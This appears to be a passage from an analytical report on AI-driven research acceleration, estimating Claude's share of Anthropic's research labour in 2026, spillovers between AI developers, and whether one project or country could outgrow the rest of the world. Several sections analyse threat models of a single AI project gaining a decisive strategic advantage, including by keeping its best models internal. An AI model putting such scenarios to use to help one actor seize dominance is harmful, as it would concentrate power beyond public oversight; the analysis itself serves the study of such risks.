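Anthropic's index allows a rough estimate of self-supply, given assumptions about how much Claude speeds up work at each level of involvement. Suppose a set of research tasks would take people 100 hours without AI. Claude leads tasks worth 26 of those hours, collaborates on 64 and has no effect on the other 10. If people need a fifth of the usual time when Claude leads and two thirds when it collaborates, they spend about 5 hours on the first group, 43 on the second and 10 on the third. They work 58 hours in total, so Claude has supplied the other 42.

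| Assumption | Speed-up where Claude leads | Speed-up where it collaborates | Overall speed-up | Share of labour Claude supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 28% |
| Middle | 5 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 42% |
| High | 20 times | 3 times | 3.1 times | 67% |

The speed-ups at each level are guesses, but the overall results are in line with other evidence. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would mean it supplied 29 to 50% of their labour. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain, which would put AI's share at 75%, above the range in the table.

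The calculation treats Anthropic's percentages as shares of the time people would need without AI. If they are shares of the time people spend now, the same speed-ups give a range of 39 to 86%. No one can tell which interpretation is correct unless Anthropic explains how it weights different tasks.

Claude's work also isn't entirely Anthropic's own, because Claude runs on rented chips. One way to divide the credit is by price. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic is credited with 85% of the value of Claude's internal work and its compute suppliers with 15%, the range in the table falls to between 24 and 57%, with 36% in the middle. This adjustment is crude, because Anthropic kept only 12 cents of every dollar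 a year earlier, when Claude was just as much its own product.

So Anthropic probably supplied between a quarter and a little over half of its own research labour in August 2026. Near the top of that range, it would have passed the crossover for this one input. Its share in early 2025 must have been close to zero.

### What one more improvement would add

This share measures how much work Anthropic would lose without Claude. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much research effort rises when the next model is slightly better, which could be very different from this share. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating that rise from the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. They multiply it by γ, a measure of how much improving the models adds compared with running more copies. Earlier studies imply that γ is about 0.15 to 0.3. To reach their threshold for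 a self-sustaining acceleration, a developer would have to spend half of its research budget on running models if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this spending, but Anthropic's filing now gives some indication. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's monthly internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its personnel costs, excluding stock, in April 2026. The monthly value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

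A 250-fold rise in eight months is almost exactly a doubling every month, so September's usage would be about 32 times April's. If Anthropic had 3,500 employees in April and paid each $35,000 a month, internal use would have been worth about $120 million that month and $3.9 billion in September. If compute cost 15 cents per dollar of that value, September's use would have cost about $600 million, which is around 18% of Anthropic's compute bill and perhaps a quarter of its research spending.

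A quarter is well short of a half, which supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that the feedback isn't yet strong enough. The result is fragile because sales and operations staff use Claude too, usage may not have grown steadily, and I. J. Good's machine that is better than any person would presumably have a much higher γ than the systems in those earlier studies. If usage kept doubling every month, its cost would pass half of the research budget within a few months, unless a shortage of chips or falling returns stopped that growth.

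About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August. Running day and night, they worked as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees, which is more than the estimated number of people who publish at AI conferences. But if each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees produced 4 times as much with Claude, the agents would have added the work of only about 16,000 people, and an hour of an agent's work would be equal to at most an eighth of an hour of an employee's. Researchers elsewhere also use AI models, including Claude, so the rest of the world's research labour is growing too.

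### What an independent check would need

The developers produce all of these series on automation and choose the definitions. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that outsiders have not verified several of its operating figures. It also has an interest in high numbers, because it sells Claude Code, the programming agent that writes much of its software, and because its core business plan, as thezvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is to use Claude to build Claude's successors. Securities law penalises false statements in a prospectus, but an accurate figure can still rest on an uninformative definition.

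Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to employees' access, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators could rate a random sample of finished tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. They could also check whether two raters agree on what counts as leading, and apply the same rules at other developers.

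Evaluators would need to track the results as well as the work. For each change to the next model's training, they could record who proposed it, who tested it and how much compute it saved. If agents led 26% of the work but contributed 5% of the savings, the index would greatly overstate their importance. It could also understate their importance, since a few discoveries by agents could be worth more than thousands of routine tasks.

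An experiment would give the best evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though they recognise this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

A developer could also randomly assign research teams to use either its newest model or the previous one for a few months. Few researchers would refuse, because everyone would still have a capable assistant. The difference in results between the two groups would show how much one generation of improvement adds to research. The developer would have to give every team the same amount of compute for experiments, because extra compute could also improve a team's results.

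## Spillovers: how fast an advance reaches other organisations

If a developer's own AI made it twice as good at research, many of its discoveries would soon reach its rivals, so it would not necessarily pull away from them. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit from one organisation's research to others who did not pay for it. Spillovers make the crossover harder to reach in two ways. A developer that learns from others gets further than it could alone, but more of its progress comes from outside. And when its own discoveries leak, the rest of the world becomes more productive, so the developer has to grow more to contribute more than everyone else.

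In a simple model, a leader's technology improves at a steady rate, and leaks let a follower close the gap at a rate of a quarter per month, with the gap measured in doublings. The follower ends up four months behind and from then on improves as fast as the leader. If the leader's technology triples every year, the leader stays 1.44 times as advanced as the follower. If the leader's technology improved ten times as fast and the leaks did not speed up, the lag would still be four months, but the leader would be 39 times as advanced. A short lag is therefore reassuring only as long as progress isn't much faster than it is now.

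### The dispute over local improvement

Hanson doubts that there will be a local singularity, in which one small group takes over the world. It could happen only if the group's innovations took long enough to spread to others. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), Hanson imagines the group's AI becoming better at innovation, or at theft, than "the entire rest of the world put together".

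If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, Yudkowsky asked in 2013, "why isn't the leading human nation vastly ahead of the runner-up economy?" His answer is that "knowledge is not contained within the borders of one country". China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, and he attributes the difference to knowledge that China could easily import. That is only part of the explanation, since China was also investing heavily and its workers were moving from farms to factories. But civilisations that had little or no contact, such as those of Europe and the Americas before 1492, developed very different levels of technology, as we would expect if he is right.

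In the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published together, Yudkowsky argued that AI systems would be more like species than countries. Human ancestors moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because a useful gene in one line could not spread to the other. The AI projects he knew of had little in common, and a system could modify its own code far more easily than it could adapt the change for a system with a different design. Even two AIs with the same code might each form their own concept of an apple, so "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". If projects stayed as different as they were then, he wrote, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put, not spread".

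Hanson accepted the point about chimpanzees, but replied that people have always copied each other's innovations, which limits how far an innovator can get ahead. He asked what would stop this from continuing: "why would innovations discovered by a single AI not spread soon to the others"? He thought the variety of designs was temporary, because new technologies usually appear in many incompatible forms and then converge on a few, after which developers can share improvements. He also cited research finding that "most value comes from many small innovations". He argued that no project could find most of these by itself, so each would do better by trading.

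Hanson supports this with the three jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry. He thinks that better ways of sharing innovations caused all three, and that the gains spread more equally each time. Three cases are very few for a trend, and the first was a biological change that other species could not copy.

The two also disagree about speed. Yudkowsky lists several conditions that would favour a local explosion, such as a small number of leading projects that publish little, but says a high enough return on self-improvement would outweigh all the others. He gives an extreme example, which he doesn't find plausible, of a project that discovers a trick that makes its AI superintelligent within five seconds. To keep up, a rival would have to find the same trick in the same five seconds. In the model above, the leader's speed would increase hugely while the lag stayed the same.

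### What has happened to their predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate to score its predictions, judges that Hanson was right about sharing between AI systems. Designs have converged on neural networks, and largely on the Transformer, so an improvement to the Transformer can help with speech and images as well as text. Engineers can adapt language models to handle pictures without great difficulty. They can also average the weights of two image generators that share a design and training data, and get a sensible blend of the two.

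The review sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, a handwritten database of facts about the world. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, but modern models don't need it. The review also says that Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how much compute AI would need, since he thought a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's. The need for compute matters for leaks because a project that needs a large data centre depends on many suppliers and is hard to hide.

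The verdict on sharing seems right about technical barriers. But the review's examples are of people reusing models and methods that others had published, so they don't show what would happen if an AI improved its own code inside a company that wanted to keep the result secret. Two of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local explosion also hold better now than in 2008, since there are only a few leading projects and they don't publish most of their research.

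Yudkowsky illustrates the opposite case, in which progress is global, with the novelist Stephen King, who earns more by selling a novel to many readers than by keeping it to himself. Frontier developers take a middle course, selling their models' output to anyone but keeping the models and the methods behind them to themselves.

Hanson later restated his view in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He argues that very large jumps in technology, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare, so a technology that combines all three must be rarer still. If one technology in ten had each property and the three were independent, only one in a thousand would have them all. But they probably aren't independent, because a company has the most reason to guard a discovery that is both large and broadly useful, although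 rivals also have the most reason to look for it. In another later essay, quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, Hanson observes that recent machine learning systems seem fairly close to each other in ability and are improving gradually.

### How economists measure spillovers

Measuring what one firm gains from another's research is difficult. The effect of a firm's own research is already hard to estimate, and every other firm might have an effect too (Van Reenen 2022, *Innovation Policies*). With 715 firms, there are 510,510 possible influences of one firm on another, far too many to estimate separately. Economists therefore assume that firms learn most from others that work on similar technology.

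Adam Jaffe introduced the usual measure of similarity in 1986. He took the share of a firm's patents that fell into each class of technology and compared it with the same shares for another firm:

closeness of firms i and j = Σ(T_i × T_j) / √(ΣT_i² × ΣT_j²)

T_i is the share of firm i's patents in a given class, and the sums run over all the classes. The result is 1 if two firms have the same mix of patents and 0 if they have no class in common. If one firm has 60% of its patents in chips and 40% in software, and another has all of its patents in software, their closeness is 0.55. Jaffe estimated how much outside research a firm could learn from by multiplying every other firm's research by its closeness to that firm and adding up the results. If the second firm had accumulated $1 billion of research, it would add about $550 million to the first firm's total.

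Jaffe estimated that if every firm increased its research by 10%, the number of patents would rise by 20%, and more than half of the increase would come from spillovers. But research by similar firms reduced the profits and market value of firms that did little research themselves.

As that second result suggests, research by another firm can teach a company something, but it can also produce a better product that takes away the company's customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects for 715 American firms over about two decades to 2001. They measured closeness in technology from patents, as Jaffe had, and closeness in the market by applying the same formula to each firm's sales in different industries. The two kinds of closeness can differ a lot. IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola all worked on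 similar technology, but IBM competed with Apple in personal computers and hardly at all with Intel.

If both effects are real, research by a firm with similar technology should raise a company's productivity and market value, while research by a competitor should lower its market value but not affect its productivity. The data broadly followed this pattern. The correlation could still be misleading, because a new opportunity may lead many firms both to spend more on research and to become more productive. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

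Bloom and colleagues put the return to society at about 55% a year and the return to the firm that did the research at about 21%. The firm's return includes sales it took from rivals. The social return excludes those sales, which are only a transfer, and includes the extra output at other firms. Small firms had lower social returns because they tended to work in technological niches with few neighbours. Frontier developers, by contrast, use similar chips and networks, so anything that does leak from one should be easy for the others to use. A 2007 version of the study also found spillovers within three high-tech sectors.

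Spillovers do not seem to have shrunk since then. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) uses three decades of data on American firms. In the working paper, which covers the years to 2015, Lucking and colleagues report that spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, and apparently larger during the boom of 1995 to 2004. The ratio of social to private returns had risen from about three to about four, so a firm receives about a quarter as much from an extra dollar of research as society does.

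These estimates may overstate how much others benefit from a secretive AI developer's work. Patents are public, so patent-based measures best track firms that disclose their inventions. The returns also measure how much others gained in total, not how soon.

William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had captured a much lower share, about 2.2% of the value of technological advances in the American economy between 1948 and 2001. They kept around 7% at first, and he assumed that competition eroded their extra profits by about 20% a year. Most of the other 98% went to customers through lower prices. A company can lose most of the value of an invention in this way without any rival learning how it works, so we can learn little about leaks from his figure.

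Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly their rivals learned about their new products and processes, and reported in 1985 that the details generally reached competitors within about a year. Competitors who knew the details still had to spend money and time on copying. In an earlier study of 48 products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitating a product cost on average about 65% as much as developing it had, and took about 70% as long.

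### Learning from others takes research of one's own

Copying is expensive partly because a firm has to understand what it copies. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called a firm's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity, and argued that firms acquire it mainly by doing research themselves. In their model, the knowledge a firm gains is

z = M + γ(θR + T)

M is the firm's own research, R is its rivals' research, θ is the fraction of R that leaks, and T is knowledge from elsewhere, such as universities. The firm can absorb a fraction γ of this outside knowledge, and γ rises with M.

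Suppose that M is 10, R is 90, θ is one half and T is 20, so 65 units of outside knowledge are available. A firm that can absorb 80% of this gains 62 units in total, including the 10 it produces itself, while one that can absorb only 10% gains 16.5. The second firm produces 61% of its knowledge itself, compared with 16% for the first, but has only about a quarter as much knowledge. A high self-supply share can therefore indicate that an organisation is bad at learning from others.

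Using a survey of American research managers, Cohen and Levinthal found that firms tended to do more of their own research in fields where outside knowledge was harder to learn. This supports their theory, since firms would have no obvious reason to do so if research only produced new inventions.

In AI, absorbing a method takes compute as well as expertise. Anyone can read about Muon, but a developer has to run expensive tests to find out whether it works in a very large model. A new training method for such models therefore spills over mainly to organisations that already own or rent many chips. This favours the other frontier developers and does little for most of the world. The need for compute also gives the United States some control over spillovers, because its limits on chip exports make it harder for Chinese developers to use ideas they already know.

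### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. This lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a certain level and an open model matching it. In late 2024, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of about a year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has found a shorter lag on cyber tasks, perhaps because a computer can check many of the results.

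The lag depends on which developers are compared. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with individual lags ranging from four to fourteen months. That average is still shorter than the year that Mansfield's firms reported, even though it measures how long followers took to match the leader's performance and Mansfield's figure measures only how long they took to learn the details of an advance.

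Reasoning models show how fast an advance can spread even if the leader discloses little. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to think before answering, but it did not publish the details of its training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model in November and its R1 model in January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

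DeepSeek published R1's method, and others reproduced parts of it within days. A group led by a doctoral student at Berkeley trained a small model in the same way to solve number puzzles, using about $30 of compute. That figure excludes the much larger cost of training the Alibaba model the group started from, and the group taught it only a narrow skill. But once the method was public, testing the idea cost almost nothing.

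Whether R1 was an independent discovery is disputed. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has denied doing so deliberately but accepts that the web pages it collected included text from those models.

### The channels

Publication is probably the most important channel through which methods spread. Outsiders had already published five of the six methods that were new in DeepSeek-V4. Papers are less useful for judging which ideas are worth trying at scale, since researchers rarely write up their failures.

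People carry that kind of knowledge when they change jobs. The eight researchers who wrote the Google paper that introduced the Transformer had all left the company by 2023. Several left to found AI companies, and one of the eight has since returned to Google. Former OpenAI employees, including some who had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, Meta announced a new AI laboratory with eleven prominent recruits, most of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

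The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic still employed 80% of its recruits after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Even at that rate, Anthropic would lose about a tenth of its staff each year, or around 500 people at its present size, though many would not be researchers or would not join a rival. People who leave may not lawfully take documents, but they still remember which approaches failed.

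A developer can also learn from a rival's model by training on its outputs, which is known as distillation. In DeepSeek's tests of R1, this worked much better for a smaller model than reinforcement learning did. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba scored 47% on the same mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1.

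Distillation has limits. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Tests of facts and problem-solving showed that the copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, although people thought they were about as good as ChatGPT. DeepSeek's result was better partly because its training examples contained the teacher model's full reasoning, which OpenAI and others now hide. A developer that relies on a teacher can follow it closely but will struggle to overtake it.

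Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion, not far below all the post-training data of some open models. This would be a substantial leak, but the accusation comes from a competitor that also supports tighter export controls, and the figures don't measure how much the copied text improved the other companies' models.

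Shared suppliers spread some advances to every customer at once. Epoch AI has estimated that the performance per dollar of leading AI chips improves by roughly 30% a year, and any developer that can buy the chips benefits. When a developer's engineers help Amazon improve its Trainium chips, Amazon's other customers may benefit too. Mercor sells expert data to several competing developers. Contracts can stop it from passing on one client's data, but its staff and experts get better at the work with each project.

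Theft is the hardest channel to measure, because some thefts are never detected. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. Stealing a finished model would be more valuable. At four bits per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 would take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would get the model's abilities immediately but would still have to work out how to build the next one.

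### Why a short lag doesn't prove that much has leaked

We can't tell from the lag between developers alone how much followers copied and how much they discovered themselves. If two developers had equally good staff, the same chips and the same rate of progress, but one started four months later, the later one would always be four months behind, even if no information passed between them. Followers can rediscover a method on their own, especially once a rival has shown that the goal is achievable.

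The atomic bomb is a useful comparison because historians know a lot about what leaked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Its spies had supplied detailed plans, but historians commonly estimate that these saved only a year or two. Without espionage, the lag might have been five or six years, so Soviet scientists still needed most of that time even with the plans.

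Measured lags can also understate how far behind followers are. Followers know which tests people use to compare models and may train for them, so they can match a leader's score without matching its usefulness. The count also starts only when the leading model becomes public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so a rival that matched it four months after release would have been eleven months behind.

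A better way to measure leakage would be to look at details that followers are unlikely to have found on their own. If several developers adopted the same unusual setting soon after an engineer moved between them, copying would be the obvious explanation. If they reached the same performance with different methods, rediscovery would be more likely. Closed developers disclose too little for outsiders to make such comparisons systematically.

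### What could slow the leaks

More secrecy would lengthen the lag, but perhaps not by much if developers keep selling their best models. Google DeepMind's reported six-month delay in publishing important papers is already longer than the average lag of open models. Rivals have kept up partly because they can test a released model, see which abilities are possible and train on its answers.

Keeping the best model for internal use would close off those sources. The developer would give up revenue, and a competitor with a slightly weaker model might take its customers. It would have more reason to accept those losses if the model greatly sped up research. A developer could also sell a weaker version and use the stronger one to build the next model. Comparisons of public models would then show competitors close behind even as the developer's actual lead grew.

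The shift from human to AI researchers could affect spillovers even more. An engineer who leaves Anthropic takes years of experience to the next employer, but the 30,000 agents on its internal platform can't leave for a competitor such as Meta. As agents do more of the work, fewer people may understand why a method succeeded, so departing employees would have less to pass on. But agents leave written records of almost everything they do, and a single theft of these records could reveal more than any employee remembers. If the developer trained later models on the records, customers might also extract some of its secrets from those models.

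Followers will also have AI agents that do research. These agents could read every new paper, try hundreds of variations and rediscover in weeks what would have taken people months. In 2008 Yudkowsky conceded that AIs able to do their own AI research could trade abstract insights, though he expected rapid improvement to start before many such AIs existed. But agents need chips to run experiments, so the followers most likely to keep up are those with nearly as much compute as the leader.

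## How large the gap to the rest of the world is

In a guest note for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Grace's piece covers the chapter where Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Christiano thought a productivity jump that large was conceivable but unlikely. A small group with better technology still does less research than everyone else combined, unless the technology makes up for the difference in size. It also usually earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it.

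The commenter diegocaleiro replied that a project wouldn't need half of the world economy. It might be enough to control a small, decisive part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and a project could also steal what others produced. Christiano answered that a 10,000-fold increase was already a modest target. It would have brought the team to $10 trillion, only an eighth of the roughly $80 trillion the world then produced each year. A 1,000-fold increase would have brought it to $1 trillion, less than the roughly $1.8 trillion spent by the world's militaries. He also thought that AI was better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm steal theirs.

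This is a good objection where power is concerned, but an army would do little to help a project make its own inputs. The small part of the economy that matters for the crossover is AI research.

### The same sum in 2026

Anthropic now seems to be the largest company that sells little besides AI. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), or about $68 billion a year at that pace. That revenue would have to grow about 1,770-fold to match world output, which is about $120 trillion a year, and 40-fold to match the world's military spending, which was about $2.7 trillion in 2024.

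OpenAI may be about the same size. In late September unnamed sources put its annualised revenue near $70 billion, which would make the multiple about 1,700. But Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites documents for OpenAI's investors that put it close to $50 billion, which would make the multiple 2,400. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships, to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) instead attributes the higher figure to investors, who started from $40 billion in August and added 70% growth that OpenAI had reported to them.

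Revenue overstates what a developer produces, because it includes the value of the compute it buys. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Subtracting compute leaves 45% of revenue and raises the multiple to about 3,900. A year earlier, the result would have been negative, because compute cost 201% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). National accountants, however, treat a firm's own research as investment and add its cost to output, which would raise Anthropic's value added to around 85% of revenue and lower the multiple to about 2,100.

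Sales figures also leave out what a company makes for itself. As diegocaleiro pointed out, if he became 10,000 times better at building houses but built only his own, the local economy would show no increase. Anthropic's internal use of Claude may have been worth about $3.9 billion in September at the prices customers pay. Adding a year of use at that rate to its revenue would lower the multiple from 1,770 to about 1,050.

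The time needed depends much more on growth than on these corrections. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. The table starts from Anthropic's $68 billion and assumes that the rest of the world's output grows by 5% a year in dollars.

| Revenue growth per year | Where that pace comes from | Years to match the rest of the world |
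|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | a fast-growing large company | 35 |
| 2-fold | illustration | 12 |
| 3.3-fold | OpenAI in 2025 | 6.5 |
| 4.7-fold | Anthropic's latest quarter, repeated four times | 5 |
| 13-fold | Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 against 2025 | 3 |

If revenue doubled every year, using the multiple of 3,900 instead of 1,770 would delay the date by only 15 months.

The projections in the last rows are very unlikely to come true. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 150% between the first and second quarters of 2026 but by only 47% in the third. Customers' incomes also limit what they can pay, so long before its sales equalled everyone else's output, the company would have to sell much of what it made to its own staff and owners, or use it to build its own factories.

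### Revenue and investors' money

Anthropic's customers now pay for nearly all of its running costs. Revenue covered 96% of them in the first half of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier, leaving an operating loss of $693 million. The net loss was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but it was mostly an accounting charge, because notes that some investors can exchange for shares became more valuable as the company did. By thezvi's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

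Anthropic will need that money for compute it has already ordered. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. About $70 billion of this, roughly a year's revenue, falls due within 12 months. In November, Anthropic's share offering and a private sale of shares raised $107.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to its founders. Together with its cash, the proceeds would cover about a quarter of the commitments. The rest would have to come from customers or new investors.

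OpenAI depends more on investors. The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and $25 billion two months later. If annualised revenue reached $50 billion in September and kept growing at the same rate, total revenue for 2026 would be just under $40 billion. That would cover about four fifths of the $50 billion OpenAI committed to compute for the year, and salaries would be an additional expense.

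Google and Meta pay for much of their AI research with advertising, and neither publishes separate accounts for its AI laboratory. Even these companies are looking for outside money. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and that SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal with Apollo to lease chips and servers. SpaceX had raised about $86 billion when it listed in June.

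Some of Anthropic's largest suppliers are also its investors. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC were among the companies that put $26 billion into Anthropic in November. Amazon and Google will together own 28.4% of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). These companies therefore provide part of the money that Anthropic spends on their chips and data centres, and they would share the gains if Anthropic pulled ahead.

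### Fields in which half is closer

A leading developer's share of AI research is hundreds of times its share of the world economy. Nobody has a reliable total for the world's spending on AI research, but compute is the largest cost, so developers' compute use is a rough guide. According to Epoch AI's figures for December 2025, OpenAI used 28% of the compute of the five developers covered. If those five did all of the world's AI research, OpenAI would have had to expand 2.5-fold to match the other four. If they did only half, OpenAI's share would have been 14%, and it would have had to expand sixfold to match everyone else.

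This is crude, because some of the compute serves customers. It also leaves out chip research, on which Nvidia alone spends more than $15 billion a year.

The gap in research labour is similar. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees produces four times as much with Claude, they do the work of about 21,000 people. If 100,000 people do AI research elsewhere and AI tools make them 1.5 times as productive, they do the work of 150,000. Anthropic's share of the total would then be 12%, and it would need about seven times as much labour to match the rest. This probably overstates Anthropic's share, since many of its employees aren't researchers and the fourfold gain is their own estimate.

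| Field | Leader | Leader's share | Growth needed to match everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output, by revenue | Anthropic | 0.06% | 1,770-fold |
| World output, by revenue minus compute | Anthropic | 0.03% | 3,900-fold |
| AI research labour, including models | Anthropic | 12% | 7-fold |
| AI research spending, judged by compute | OpenAI | 14–28% | 2.5- to 6-fold |

One or two generations of much better models could close a sevenfold gap, but only if Anthropic kept them to itself. If it sold them, the researchers it was trying to overtake would become more productive too.

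### How a share can jump without growth

Christiano also described how a firm could gain a large share of the world's resources without acquiring any more of them. If AI research capacity suddenly became far more important than land, factories or oil, a company's share could rise from 0.01% to 90%.

Suppose that all the world's assets are worth 100,000 units, that AI research capacity accounts for 500 of them, and that one company owns a fifth of that capacity, or 0.1% of the world's assets. If AI research capacity became 1,000 times as valuable and nothing else changed, the company's share of the world's assets would rise to about 17% without it adding any chips or staff.

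Its share could never rise above a fifth, however, because its competitors' research capacity would become more valuable too. To reach 90%, a company would have to own at least 90% of whatever had become valuable. No developer in the table has as much as a third of its field, so this rise in value alone could not give any of them more than half of the world's resources.

The change would also have to surprise people. If they saw it coming, they would buy or build their own research capacity, and the price of that capacity would rise before the company could profit much. Christiano thought such a surprise fairly unlikely, and investors already seem to expect some of the change. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the opening price valued the company at about $2 trillion. That is about 0.5% of the world's productive physical capital, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion,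 and this percentage is roughly nine times Anthropic's share of world output.

### What a project would have to control

How much a project could do without its suppliers depends on which parts of AI development are automated. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three possibilities. In a software explosion, AI does the work of AI researchers, improving algorithms and data while running on existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion, it also does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In a full-stack explosion, robots also mine the materials and build and run the chip factories.

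| Explosion | What the project needs | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who else has power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | chips it already has, and algorithms | training a model, about 3 months | 50% | possibly nobody, if one company pulls far ahead |
| AI-technology | also chip research | putting new designs into production, many months | 75% | chip companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
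| Full-stack | also factories, mines, energy and robots | building chip factories, years | 90% | many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are rough guesses. They apply once AI has fully automated the work in question, and they don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war.

Forethought expects software to come first, partly because a developer can train its models on records of its own staff's work. Much of the knowledge behind chips, however, passes between specialists inside companies that AI developers don't own.

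A developer could come closest to supplying itself in a software explosion, but Forethought thinks this kind of explosion is the least likely to accelerate and the first to run out of improvements. It estimates that better software could multiply effective compute by about a trillion before reaching physical limits, and that better chips and more factories could multiply it by another 100 billion. These limits are extremely uncertain. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software progress slows after a roughly thousandfold gain, and further progress has to wait for new chips. The leading developer would then need its suppliers again, and its rivals would have time to catch up.

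### Whether a country could outgrow the world

A country contains many companies and can make far more of its own inputs. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of whether one could outgrow the rest of the world, starts from a law under which larger economies grow faster:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose two countries start at 60 and 40, k is 0.01, and they share neither goods nor ideas. The larger country's share of their combined output rises from 60% at the start to 69% at time 1, 86% at time 1.5 and 93% at time 1.6. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, its share would stay at 60%.

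The United States produces about a quarter of world output and would need more than half to exceed the rest of the world. Together with its allies, it already produces more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise could take the United States alone to about 70%.

Davidson finds copying by other countries the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. The leading country could ban exports of its best technology, but its companies would lose a lot of money. Most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere, so an American AI company could earn more by directing German workers to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of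 the profit. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could still outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

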